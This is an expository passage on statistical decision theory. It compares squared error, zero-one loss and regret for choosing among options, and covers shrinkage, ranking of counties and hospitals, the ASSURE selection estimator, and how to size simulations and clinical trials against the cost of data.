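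The choice of loss can therefore change which prediction method comes out best. *A decision-theoretic approach to the evaluation of machine learning algorithms* compares four families of models that predict the activity of molecules to help chemists choose which to test first. Random forests did best on mean squared error, but tied for best with deep learning on losses that depend on how early the active molecules appear in the ranking. A random forest cannot predict an activity higher than any in its training data, so if those data leave out the most active molecules, its squared error rises even if it still ranks those molecules near the top.

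### Manski's criticism

Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, attributes the use of squared and absolute error to tradition and mathematical convenience. He would instead judge an estimate by the regret of the choices it leads to.

His example is a doctor who must either watch a patient or treat aggressively. Watching is worth 1 if the patient turns out to be well and 0 if the patient is ill. Aggressive treatment is worth 0.6 either way, because it stops the illness but has side effects. If the probability of illness is $p$, watching is worth $1 - p$ on average, so the doctor should treat when $p$ is above 0.4. A wrong decision has a regret of $|p - 0.4|$, so an inaccurate estimate of $p$ causes no regret if it is on the same side of 0.4 as $p$.

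Suppose the patient is a woman with a disorder that causes bleeding, and the doctor has data on ten women and ten men. The doctor believes that the probability of a critical bleed is between 0.2 and 0.6 for women, and that the probability for men is within 0.1 of the probability for women. An estimate from the women's data alone is unbiased but noisy, and adding the men's data reduces the noise but may introduce bias. Manski computed the worst-case expected regret for several ways of weighting the two groups' data.

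| Weight on the women's data | Worst-case expected regret |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (all patients count equally) | 0.041 |
| 0.6 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 |
| 1 (women only) | 0.040 |

A weight of about 0.58 gives the lowest worst-case mean squared error in this problem. That is too much pooling for the doctor's purpose, but it does little harm, since the worst-case regret at a weight of 0.6 is only about a tenth above the minimum. In this example, minimizing squared error is a reasonable substitute for minimizing regret and far better than ignoring the men's data.

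Manski also objects to how researchers average the loss. In machine learning, they usually fit an algorithm to one sample and measure its errors on another. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, would instead average over all possible training samples, then find the worst case over all the populations thought possible. They still allow mean squared error as the measure of accuracy, with regret defined as the excess over the error of the best possible predictor. If an event has probability $p$ and someone predicts $q$, the expected squared error is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The best prediction is $p$, so when the task is to predict, the regret is $(q-p)^2$, which is the squared error of $q$ as an estimate of $p$.

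### Shrinkage

Sample means are not the estimates with the lowest total squared error. Noise spreads them out more than the true values, so the highest sample means tend to be too high and the lowest too low. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling every estimate towards a common mean. Suppose the true values have a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the sample mean $y_i$ of option $i$ has error variance $\sigma_i^2$. The posterior mean is then

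$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(y_i - m) .$$

If both variances are 1, each estimate moves halfway to the common mean, and its expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5.

The analyst can estimate $m$ and $\tau^2$ from the sample means themselves. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, give a formula due to Efron and Morris for $k$ options whose error variances are all 1:

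$$\bar{y} + \left(1 - \frac{k-3}{S}\right)(y_i - \bar{y}), \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^k (y_j - \bar{y})^2 .$$

With ten options and $S = 14$, the multiplier is $1 - 7/14 = 0.5$. This formula descends from a 1961 estimator by James and Stein, who surprised statisticians by showing that shrinkage lowers the total expected squared error whatever the true values are, provided there are at least three options. (The version above needs at least four.)

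When all the options have the same precision, shrinkage applies the same multiplier to each, so their order doesn't change. An analyst can halve the squared error this way without changing the pick or the regret. The one exception is when $S$ is smaller than $k - 3$, which makes the multiplier negative and would reverse the ranking. Statisticians usually replace a negative multiplier with zero, which makes all the estimates equal.

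When the estimates differ in precision, shrinkage can change the ranking of the options because it pulls noisier estimates further toward the prior mean. Suppose $m = 0$ and $\tau^2 = 1$. Option A has a sample mean of 2 with an error variance of 1, and option B has a sample mean of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The posterior means are 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so B becomes the better choice under regret.

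Gu and Koenker (2023), in their *Reply to* comments on their study of rankings, show how much this can matter. They looked for the top ten of the 100 most populous American counties, using estimates of how much growing up in each county improves a child's later income. Bucks County had the second-highest estimate, 0.348, with a standard error of 0.176. Macomb County had an estimate of 0.347, with a standard error of 0.109. Macomb made the list at every level of strictness they tried, but Bucks never did. The data suggested that most counties have effects near zero and a few have effects near 0.4. The estimate for Bucks is noisy enough that its true effect is probably near zero, while Macomb's is probably near 0.4.

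### Selecting many units at once

Gu and Koenker compare two ways to choose the top group from a long list of units, ranking them by posterior mean or by the probability of being in the top group. For a group of fixed size, ranking by posterior mean minimises expected regret, while ranking by probability minimises the expected number of selected units that do not belong in it.

Suppose the true values have a standard normal distribution and an official wants to find the units in the top 5%, those with values above 1.645. A unit with a posterior mean of 1.2 and an error standard deviation of 0.5 has a 16% chance of belonging to this group. A unit with a posterior mean of 1.1 and an error standard deviation of 1 has a 22% chance. The more precisely measured unit therefore ranks higher by posterior mean but lower by probability of belonging. In the simulations, ranking by probability found slightly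 more of the true top units.

Both rankings make many mistakes when the data are noisy. If the noise has the same variance as the true values and the official selects the top tenth, 53% of the units selected are not in the true top tenth, even if the official knows the exact distribution of true values. But half of these units are within about half a standard deviation of the cutoff. The average true value of the selected units is 1.24, compared with 1.75 for the true top tenth and 0 for a random tenth, so the official still gets 71% of the possible gain.

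An analyst who ranks by probability also has to choose which probability to use. In one example, the true value is 5 for 5% of the units, 0.5 for 10% and −1 for the rest. The aim is to find the top 5% while keeping wrong selections to about one in ten. Ranking by the probability of being in the top 5% finds 69% of them. Ranking by the probability of having a value above zero finds only 39%, because it favours units that are certain to be slightly above zero over units that are probably far above it.

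### Estimating the payoff of a selection rule

Often there is no fixed number to select. A technology company can adopt as many website changes as it likes, and should adopt each one that is worth more than it costs. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Selection Decisions*, study rules that select unit $i$ when its estimate $Y_i$ exceeds a threshold $\delta_i$. If the unit's true value is $\mu_i$ and selecting it costs $k_i$, the average payoff of the rule is

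$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,Y_i > \delta_i} (\mu_i - k_i) ,$$

where $n$ is the number of units and the sum covers only those that the rule selects. The best possible payoff does not depend on the rule, so a rule with a higher payoff has a lower regret.

For a single unit, setting the threshold equal to the cost minimizes the maximum regret. With many units, the analyst can use the data to find a better threshold. In an example from the statistician Herbert Robbins, every true value is either 1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and selecting is free. Selecting every unit with a positive estimate is wrong 16% of the time. If three quarters of the true values are 1, the analyst can learn this from the average estimate and lower the threshold to −0.55, which cuts the error rate to 13%.

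Comparing thresholds is difficult because the true values $\mu_i$ are unknown, and replacing them with the estimates $Y_i$ gives a misleading answer. Suppose every unit is worth exactly 0, costs nothing and has a noise standard deviation of 1, and the rule selects units with positive estimates. The estimates of the selected half average 0.80, so the rule appears to gain 0.40 per unit when it gains nothing. This calculation also always favours a threshold equal to the cost.

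Chen and colleagues remove the bias with an identity that the statistician Charles Stein made famous. If $Y$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu - k)\,\mathbf{1}(Y > \delta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - k)\,\mathbf{1}(Y > \delta)\big] - \sigma^2 f(\delta) ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(Y > \delta)$ is 1 if $Y$ exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $f(\delta)$ is the probability density of $Y$ at the threshold. The last term measures how much of the apparent payoff is luck. In the example it equals 0.40, which brings the estimated payoff down to the correct value of zero. The analyst can estimate it from the data, because the density at the threshold is high when many estimates fall close to it.

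Their estimator, called ASSURE, does this by smoothing the jump at the threshold:

$$\hat W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big[F_h(t_i)\,(Y_i - k_i) - \kappa_h(t_i)\,\sigma_i\big] .$$

Here $t_i = (Y_i - \delta_i)/\sigma_i$ is how far the estimate lies above the threshold, in standard errors. The function $F_h$ rises from 0 to 1 around $t_i = 0$, and $\kappa_h$ is its slope. A smaller width $h$ reduces bias but adds noise. No estimator of this payoff is exactly unbiased, except for some that are too erratic to be useful. With the recommended shape and width, the bias shrinks slightly faster than $1/n$. For 331 units, it is below 0.03% of a unit's net payoff.

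The analyst can then try many thresholds and keep the ones with the highest estimated payoff. In a simulation with 1,500 units, Chen and colleagues compared this method with choosing the amount of shrinkage that minimises an estimate of squared error. Both methods assumed that the average true value is linear in the logarithm of the standard error, but the real relationship had a sharp hump.

| Rule | Average payoff |
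|---|---|
| Select every positive estimate | 0.201 |
| Shrinkage tuned for squared error | 0.227 |
| Shrinkage tuned for payoff | 0.267 |
| Best possible rule of this form | 0.278 |
| Posterior means from the correct model | 0.295 |

Tuning for squared error made the estimates fairly accurate overall but put many units slightly above zero when they should have been below it. Tuning for payoff produced worse estimates but better selections, because it fitted the line where the estimates cross zero. If the straight-line model had been correct, the two methods would have performed almost equally well.

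The real applications fit this pattern. One was to recommend American Census tracts where Black children from poorer families do well as adults. Tuning for payoff clearly helped with simple models but made little difference with more flexible ones.

The employer data came from an experiment that sent fictitious job applications to 108 large companies and measured how much more often they contacted white applicants than Black ones. The aim was to choose which companies to investigate. A simple shrinkage rule with conventional tuning had a payoff 39% below that of a more flexible model. Tuning the rule for payoff reduced the shortfall to 25%, so switching to the flexible model improved the payoff more than better tuning did.

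The third data set covers 331 experiments at Netflix. Companies often adopt a change only if its estimated effect is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If adopting a change costs nothing, ASSURE estimates that the best threshold is close to zero. The 1.96 threshold would make sense only if adoption cost about twice the median estimated effect. The data were disguised before release, so these numbers can't be used to advise Netflix.

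ASSURE requires estimates that are approximately normal with known standard errors. It also needs many units because it uses the spread of all their estimates, so it offers little to a farmer choosing among three fertilisers.

### Publishing a whole ranking

Squared error can also apply to ranks. Laird and Louis in 1989, and Lin, Louis, Paddock and Ridgeway in 2006, studied a loss that adds up the squared differences between estimated and true ranks:

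$$\sum_{i=1}^k (\hat R_i - R_i)^2 .$$

As with any squared error, the best estimate is the posterior average, so each option gets its expected rank:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid x] = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} P(\theta_j > \theta_i \mid x) .$$

This is the mean rank behind SUCRA, so ranking medical treatments by SUCRA also orders them by their best estimated ranks under this loss.

In the near-duplicates example, fertilisers A and C are almost identical and B is uncertain. B comes first with probability 0.42 and last otherwise, so its expected rank is 2.16, while A and C each have an expected rank of 1.92. Expected rank therefore puts B last, as regret does, although B is the most likely to be best. The three expected ranks are close together, so a reader can see that the data barely separate the options. If a publisher needs whole-number ranks, sorting the options by expected rank gives the list with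 the smallest expected loss.

Squared-error loss on ranks suits a league table in which every position matters to someone, such as a ranking of 100 hospitals for patients who can use only the ones nearby. It is less suited to choosing the best hospital. Ranking the best hospital sixth adds 25 to the loss, and so does ranking the 90th hospital 95th, but only the first mistake affects someone looking for the best one.

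### Estimates for many uses

The best case for squared error is that the person making the estimates often does not know what decisions they will serve. Suppose a laboratory publishes an estimate $\hat\theta$ for a fertiliser whose true value is $\theta$. Each farmer who reads it compares the new fertiliser with a current one of known value $c$. A farmer chooses wrongly only if $c$ lies between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta$, and the regret is then $|\theta - c|$. Adding up the regret over all possible values of $c$ gives

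$$\int_{\min(\theta, \hat\theta)}^{\max(\theta, \hat\theta)} |\theta - c| \, dc = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat\theta - \theta)^2 .$$

If the farmers' current fertilisers are spread evenly over the range, minimising squared error minimises their total regret. Manski's doctor instead faces one decision with a known cutoff of 0.4.

An analyst whose estimates will have many uses still has to decide which uses matter. Ginestet (2011), in *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology*, notes that epidemiologists usually publish one set of estimates, because several sets made for different purposes would contradict each other. They usually choose posterior means. In Ginestet's simulations, these were close to optimal for deciding which areas or hospitals were above a given level of risk, as long as false positives and false negatives were weighted equally.

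Posterior means understate how much the units vary, because shrinkage makes the estimates too similar. Suppose 1,000 areas have true risks with a standard normal distribution, and the noise also has variance 1. About 23 areas have a true risk above 2. Only about 2 have a posterior mean above 2, while about 79 have a raw estimate above 2. A health ministry that counted dangerous areas from either set of estimates would get its budget badly wrong. Shen and Louis proposed a compromise in 1998 called triple-goal estimates, which aim to give a realistic spread, good ranks and reasonable individual values all at once. Ginestet found that they described the spread better than the other sets of estimates tested.

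### How good is the winner?

Someone who picks the option with the largest sample mean usually also wants to know how good it is, but that sample mean tends to overestimate the option's true value. Suppose ten fertilisers all have a true value of 10, and each sample mean has a standard error of 1. The largest sample mean is 11.5 on average. A farmer who picks that fertiliser has zero regret, because all ten are equally good, but a farmer who expects a yield of 11.5 will be disappointed and may have paid too much. Neither regret nor zero-one loss measures this error in the estimate.

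One remedy is to choose with half of the data and estimate the winner's value with the other half. The second half played no part in the choice, so its average is unbiased. But choosing with less data makes the choice worse. With two options, the worst-case expected regret rises by about 41%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Running a new trial of the winner alone allows all the original data to be used for the choice, but requires more observations.

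An analyst who has only the final estimates can split them artificially, a method that Chen and colleagues also use. For an estimate $Y$ with standard error $\sigma$, the analyst draws a standard normal random number $Q$ and computes $Y + \sigma Q$ and $Y - \sigma Q$. These two numbers are independent, and each is as noisy as an estimate from half the data. The analyst can use one to choose an option and the other to report its estimated value.

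Shrinkage is another remedy, and it does not require splitting the data. If the prior is right, an option's posterior mean is its average true value given the data, so the winner's posterior mean is correct on average however the analyst uses the data to choose. With ten options, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the largest sample mean is on average 2.18 above the prior mean, while that option's true value and posterior mean are both on average 1.09 above it.

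If the prior is wrong, shrinkage can make the winner's estimate worse. Koenker and Gu note that shrinkage improves the estimates as a whole but not necessarily each one. Suppose nine of ten options are worth 0 and one is worth 5, with a noise variance of 1. The formula from Efron and Morris lowers the total expected squared error from 10 to about 8.2, but its estimate for the best option is on average about 1 too low. The formula assumes a normal prior, under which such an outlier is very unlikely. Koenker and Gu prefer to estimate the shape of the prior from the data, which allows for a few exceptional options when there are enough options to learn from.

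## How much data each loss calls for

How often the analyst picks the wrong option depends on how much data they collect, which is often up to them. The choice of loss can change the amount of data needed by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to switch a factory to a new layout. The current layout has a known payoff, taken as zero, and the new one has an unknown payoff $\theta$, in euros over its lifetime. Each simulation run costs €1 and returns $\theta$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ = €100,000. The engineer makes $n$ runs and adopts the new layout if the average result is positive. Chick and colleagues use these figures to compare ways of choosing $n$.

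### A guaranteed chance of picking the best

Under zero-one loss, the engineer needs a margin $\delta$, because no sample size limits the error probability for options that are nearly tied. Suppose the engineer wants an error probability of at most $\alpha$ whenever the gap is at least $\delta$. Errors are most frequent when the gap is exactly $\delta$, where their probability is $\Phi(-\delta\sqrt{n}/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

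$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 ,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For a margin of €2,000 and an error probability of 5%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and the engineer needs about 6,760 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

Bechhofer's 1954 problem has $k$ options with unknown values. The hardest case in the preference zone is the one where every rival is exactly $\delta$ worse than the best, since moving a rival further down only makes it less likely to win. The number of observations per option is then the smallest $n$ for which

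$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi\!\left(u + \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)^{k-1} \phi(u)\, du \ \ge\ 1 - \alpha .$$

For each possible error $u$ in the best option's sample mean, measured in standard errors, the integrand contains the chance that all $k-1$ rivals have lower sample means. With the engineer's noise and margin, the required sample is about 13,500 runs per layout for two new layouts, 18,400 for three and 29,200 for ten. The number per layout grows slowly, but ten layouts need 292,000 runs in total.

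None of these formulas includes the €1 cost of a run, so the engineer would make the same number of runs if each one cost €100 or a hundredth of a cent.

### A cap on expected regret

Expected regret has a worst case that shrinks as data accumulate, so the engineer can cap it without setting a margin. For one unknown mean, the risk curve peaks at about $0.17\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the peak at or below a cap $\Delta$ requires

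$$n = \left(\frac{0.17\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

A correct-selection guarantee that allows a 5% chance of losing €2,000 allows an expected loss of €100 at that gap, but expected regret can be higher at smaller gaps, where errors are more likely. With 6,760 runs, expected regret peaks at a gap of about €910, where the engineer errs 23% of the time and loses €207 on average. Capping it at €100 for every possible gap takes about 28,900 runs, more than four times as many. Whether a cap on regret takes fewer runs than a guarantee of correct selection therefore depends on the size of the cap.

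The formula needs the noise level $\sigma$, which engineers rarely know in advance. Chick (2003), in *Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures*, solved this with two stages of sampling. The analyst first takes $n_0$ observations of each option and computes each sample variance $s_i^2$. Option $i$ then gets a total of

$$n_i = \max\{n_0,\ g^2 s_i^2\}$$

observations, rounded up, and the analyst picks the option with the largest overall sample mean. Noisier options get more observations, so each sample mean ends up with a standard error of roughly $1/g$. The worst-case expected regret of a comparison between two options is then a constant divided by $g$. The constant is 0.289 if the first stage has 5 observations per option, 0.260 for 10 and 0.250 for 20. If the variances were known it would be 0.240, so having to estimate them from 10 observations costs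 about 17% more data.

With $k$ options, the expected regret is at most the sum of the expected regrets from comparing the best option with each rival. If the engineer has five layouts, makes ten initial runs of each, and wants to cap expected regret at €4,000, each of the four comparisons may contribute up to €1,000, so $g$ is 0.260/1,000. A layout whose initial runs have a sample standard deviation of €100,000 then needs 678 runs in total, including those ten.

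Adding up the comparisons makes the procedure cautious, because the best option can lose to only one rival at a time. In Chick's simulations with three options, the largest expected regret was about 0.45, compared with the 0.58 allowed by the sum. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the cap on expected regret, so the procedure uses about 60% more observations than necessary.

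Chick and Wu (2005), in *Selection Procedures with Frequentist Expected Opportunity Cost Bounds*, developed the method further and showed that several older procedures, designed only to guarantee correct selection, also limit expected regret. One is Yosef Rinott's two-stage procedure from 1978, which sets sample sizes in the same way but with a different constant in place of $g$. Chick worked out a case with two options, five first-stage observations, a margin of 1 and a 95% guarantee. The expected regret is at most 0.05 when the gap equals the margin, but the limit over all gaps is 0.093, reached at a gap of 0.43. The engineer's example had the same pattern.

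Limiting squared error also limits regret. If the root mean squared error of the average is at most $\Delta$, expected regret is below $\Delta$. But this takes $(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs, about 35 times as many as the regret formula gives.

### Clinical trials

Medical researchers usually set the size of a trial by a power calculation. They specify an effect they would not want to miss, then enrol enough patients for a hypothesis test to detect it with 80% or 90% probability and a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, instead propose enrolling enough patients to keep the worst-case expected regret below a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

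They calculated exact sample sizes for two treatments that either succeed or fail. These are the numbers of patients needed on each treatment.

| Largest expected regret allowed | Adopt the treatment with more successes | Adopt the new treatment only if a 5% test is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 |

In the top row, the test needs about 24 times as many patients as picking the winner does. This is because its worst-case expected regret is about five times as high at any sample size, and regret falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of that size.

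A trial with 80% power to detect an effect of 0.10 (ten more successes per hundred patients) needs 309 patients on each treatment. If the true effect is 0.10, the test misses it 20% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.02. But Manski and Tetenov find that the largest expected regret is 0.0338. By the normal approximation, it occurs at an effect of about 0.06, which the test misses 57% of the time. The power calculation leaves this out because it uses only one effect size. If doctors instead adopted whichever treatment did better in the same trial, the largest expected regret would be about 0.007.

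When there are more than two treatments, exact calculations are hard, but Manski and Tetenov prove that some sample sizes are large enough. For $k$ treatments whose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, picking the largest sample mean keeps expected regret within $\varepsilon$ if each treatment has at least

$$n = \frac{\ln k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

patients. They apply a slightly sharper version to a trial of seven drugs for high blood pressure, whose designers considered a difference of 0.15 clinically important. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, 81 patients per drug are enough, while the trial had between 178 and 188. Even 81 may be far more than necessary. For two treatments and a tolerance of 0.01, the sharper version asks for about 4,300 patients per treatment, when 145 are enough if outcomes are success or failure.

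Setting $\varepsilon$ equal to the smallest clinically important difference, as Manski and Tetenov suggest, is lenient. For two treatments and a difference of 0.15, it requires only one patient on each, and few doctors would choose a drug on that basis. Expected regret is the difference between the two treatments multiplied by the chance of picking the worse one. The conventional trial above allows an expected regret of 0.02 at its chosen effect, a fifth of that effect. A cap of 0.02 requires about 36 patients per treatment, still far fewer than the trial's 309.

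The smaller trial protects less against adopting a worse treatment. If the new treatment is worse by 0.10, doctors adopt it about 20% of the time when they follow a trial with 36 patients per treatment, but almost never when they follow one with 309 per treatment and a significance test. The extra 273 patients per treatment mainly guard against this mistake, so they are worth enrolling only if it does much more harm than failing to adopt a better treatment.

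In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) applies the idea to a melanoma trial of 1,939 patients that compared lymph node removal with observation. The investigators considered a difference of five percentage points in survival meaningful and accepted a 17% chance of missing it, which gives an expected regret of $0.17 \times 0.05 = 0.0085$. Manski and Tetenov counted lymphedema, a swelling that the surgery can cause, as a loss of one fifth of the value of survival. They found that 488 patients were enough to keep expected regret below 0.0085 whatever the true effects are. A test with the original trial's power has a worst-case expected regret about twice as large, at an effect below five points.

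Some regret doesn't depend on sample size. If a tenth of the patients who will receive the treatment could never have joined the trial, for example because of their age, and nothing is known about how they respond, the guarantee on regret weakens by up to 0.1 however many others enrol. Doctors may also want to choose treatments separately for different groups of patients. Manski and Tetenov minimise their bound on average regret for a fixed number of patients by sampling each group in proportion to its share of the population raised to the power two thirds, so a group eight times as common as another contributes four times as many patients.

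### Adding the cost of the data

Someone still has to choose the cap on regret. A cap of 0.01 requires 145 patients per treatment whether 200 or two million people will later get the winning treatment, and whether enrolling a patient costs €10 or €50,000. Regret is measured in units of payoff, so if the cost of data can be expressed in the same units, the analyst can add the two and minimise the total. An error probability has no units, so the analyst must put a value on an error before adding it to the cost of data.

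Herman Chernoff formulated the problem this way in 1961, for testing whether a normal mean is positive or negative, and Morris DeGroot covered it in a 1970 textbook. Chernoff later called the early sequential tests that relied on indifference zones "rather primitive". Chick and colleagues call Chernoff's approach the economics of selection, and their 2026 paper extends it to analysts who want to guard against the worst case instead of using a prior.

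If each run costs $c$, the engineer's worst-case total cost is

$$c\,n + \frac{0.17\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The next run is worth making as long as it lowers the second term by more than $c$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$n^* = \left(\frac{0.17\,\sigma}{2c}\right)^{2/3} .$$

With $\sigma$ = €100,000 and $c$ = €1, this is about 416 runs. The engineer spends €416 on simulation and faces an expected regret of at most €833, for a total of at most €1,249. Under this formula, the worst-case regret is always twice the sampling cost.

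At a gap of €2,000, the engineer who makes 416 runs picks the wrong layout 34% of the time. Cutting that error rate to 5% takes 6,760 runs. This lowers the expected regret from €683 to €100, but the extra runs cost more than €6,300.

This formula covers every possible gap. Chick and colleagues also solve the problem when the engineer rules out gaps smaller than a margin $\delta$. The solution is the same as long as the gap with the worst expected regret is larger than $\delta$. When runs are cheap enough, the sample is so large that this gap falls below the margin, and the worst case is then a gap of exactly $\delta$. The best sample size in that case satisfies

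$$c = \frac{\delta^3\,\phi(d)}{2\sigma^2 d}, \qquad d = \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} .$$

For a margin of €2,000, the switch happens when a run costs €0.16. The table compares this method with the 5% guarantee. Total costs are for the worst case over all gaps of at least €2,000.

| Cost per run | Runs, lowest total cost | Error probability at a gap of €2,000 | Total cost | Runs, 5% guarantee | Total cost |
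|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 90 | 42% | €2,692 | 6,764 | €67,740 |
| €1 | 416 | 34% | €1,249 | 6,764 | €6,864 |
| €0.125 | 1,903 | 19% | €621 | 6,764 | €945 |
| €0.025 | 6,776 | 5% | €269 | 6,764 | €269 |
| €0.001 | 20,146 | 0.2% | €25 | 6,764 | €107 |

The two methods give the same number of runs when a run costs about 2.5 euro cents. Below that price, the 5% guarantee requires too few runs. An engineer who pays a tenth of a cent per run should make about 20,000 runs, which would reduce the error rate at that gap to 0.2%.

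The same idea works with several options and unknown variances. The engineer uses the two-stage procedure for capping regret, but chooses $g$ to minimise the sum of the cap and the sampling cost. With Chick's constants, five layouts, ten initial runs each and a cost of €1 per run, this gives about 477 runs per layout and a cap of roughly €4,770. The variances must be bounded, because the procedure samples in proportion to them and its worst-case cost would otherwise be infinite. In simulations with five options, Chick and colleagues found that using first-stage sample variances did almost as well as knowing the true ones. Rinott's procedure took the same number of observations whatever the sampling cost, so it compared worst when sampling was expensive. No two-stage method had the lowest total cost in every case they tried.

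### Averaging over a prior

An engineer with a prior distribution can minimise the average total cost instead of the worst case. Suppose $\theta$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. After $n$ runs, the engineer adopts the new layout if its posterior mean $m_n$ is positive. The average payoff of this choice, given the data, is $\max(m_n, 0)$, while someone who knew $\theta$ would get $\max(\theta, 0)$. The expected regret, averaged over both the data and the prior, is therefore

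$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta, 0)] - \mathbb{E}[\max(m_n, 0)] .$$

Before any runs, the engineer does not know what $m_n$ will be. It has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

$$s_n = \sigma_0 \sqrt{\frac{n}{n + n_0}}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2} ,$$

where $n_0$ is now the number of observations that the prior is worth. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ has an average positive part of $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$. The expected total cost is then

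$$c\,n + \frac{\sigma_0 - s_n}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

With no data, $s_n$ is 0 and the engineer loses $0.4\sigma_0$ on average. As $n$ grows, $s_n$ approaches $\sigma_0$ and the loss disappears. If the prior mean is $\mu_0$ instead of 0, the expected regret becomes

$$\sigma_0\,\Psi\!\left(\frac{|\mu_0|}{\sigma_0}\right) - s_n\,\Psi\!\left(\frac{|\mu_0|}{s_n}\right), \qquad \Psi(z) = \phi(z) - z\,\Phi(-z) .$$

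This is smaller, because the engineer starts with a good idea of which layout is better.

Chick and colleagues give the prior the weight of five observations, so $\sigma_0$ is about €44,700. The total is lowest, at about €419, with 207 runs, half as many as in the worst-case calculation. The worst case for 416 runs is a gap of about €3,700, and under this prior the gap is that small less than 7% of the time. The best number of runs is moderately sensitive to the prior, and would rise to about 340 if $\sigma_0$ were a tenth as large.

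Regret averaged over the prior also falls faster as the sample grows. An error is likely only when the gap is within a standard error or two of zero. Quadrupling the sample halves both the prior probability of such a gap and the regret from a typical error, so average regret falls to a quarter, whereas worst-case regret falls to a half. The optimal number of runs then grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of the stakes to the cost per run.

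An engineer who can look at the results after each run does better still. Under the best rule, the engineer stops when the posterior mean is far enough from zero, and the required distance shrinks as runs accumulate. In this example, the rule takes about 119 runs on average. The expected total cost is about €195, less than half that of the best fixed number, and both parts of the cost are lower. When one layout is clearly better, the engineer stops early, and the money saved pays for many more runs in close cases. The number of runs therefore varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 164.

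No error rate chosen in advance reproduces this rule, because the posterior probability of a wrong pick at stopping is lowest when the engineer stops early and rises with the number of runs. Early on, the true value could still be far from its estimate, so a mistake could be expensive and the engineer needs stronger evidence to stop. After many runs, only small gaps remain plausible, so further sampling isn't worth the money.

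### What a unit of payoff is worth

The most common objection to these methods is that they require putting a price on outcomes. An engineer can often express a layout's payoff in euros, but a doctor comparing survival rates has to decide how much a saved life is worth relative to the cost of a trial and guess how many future patients will get the winning treatment. Setting a 5% error rate seems to avoid these questions.

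The 5% guarantee implies a trade-off between simulation cost and lost payoff. In the table, 6,764 runs minimise the total cost only when a run costs about €0.025. An engineer who pays €1 per run and still requires the 5% guarantee is acting as if each euro of lost payoff mattered as much as forty euros spent on simulation. That may be reasonable if the engineer's estimate leaves out some benefits of a better layout, but it is probably not what the engineer intended.

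The price also doesn't have to be accurate. If the engineer makes $r$ times the ideal number of runs, the worst-case total cost is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(r + \frac{2}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

times the minimum. Doubling the ideal number adds 14% and halving it adds 11%. Getting the price wrong by a factor of two changes the number of runs by only about 60%, and raises the total cost by 5 or 6%. The 5% guarantee, at €1 per run, is off by a factor of 16 and costs more than five times the minimum. An engineer with even a rough idea of the stakes can do much better than that.

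Chick and colleagues suggest that medical researchers could count patients instead of money, weighing the number who get the worse treatment during a trial against the number expected to get it afterwards. This removes the need for a price, but the loss from each observation then depends on the unknown gap between the treatments.

### When the test is part of the harm

Suppose a clinic will treat $N$ patients. It tests two treatments on $m$ of them, half on each, then gives everyone else the treatment with the higher average. Researchers call this a test-and-roll experiment. If the treatments differ by $\tau$ and the probability of picking the worse one is $e$, the total regret is

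$$\frac{m}{2}|\tau| + (N - m)\,|\tau|\,e .$$

The first term is the harm done by the test, since half the patients in it get the worse treatment. The second term is the harm to everyone else if the test picks that treatment.

*How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) shows that minimising the worst case of this total gives no guidance unless the clinic can put upper bounds on both the effect and the noise. If the effect can be arbitrarily large, the harm from the test can be too, so the worst case is infinite for every $m$. If the effect is at most $B$ but the noise can be arbitrarily large, the test may provide almost no information. The worst case is then $NB/2$ for every $m$, so all sample sizes are equally good by this criterion. The engineer did not have this problem because a simulation run costs €1 however bad the layout is.

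Limits on the effect and the standard deviations make the calculation possible, but the best test size depends heavily on those limits. In one example with 500 patients, outcomes have standard deviations of 2 under one treatment and 4 under the other. The best test has 100 patients if the effect is at most 1, 56 if it is at most 3, and 24 if it is at most 10. A clinic that allows for larger effects should run a smaller test, because large effects make the test more harmful. When each outcome is either a success or a failure, the effect cannot exceed 1 and the standard deviation cannot exceed one half, so limits already exist. A clinic might still rule out an effect of 1 as absurd, which could change the answer.

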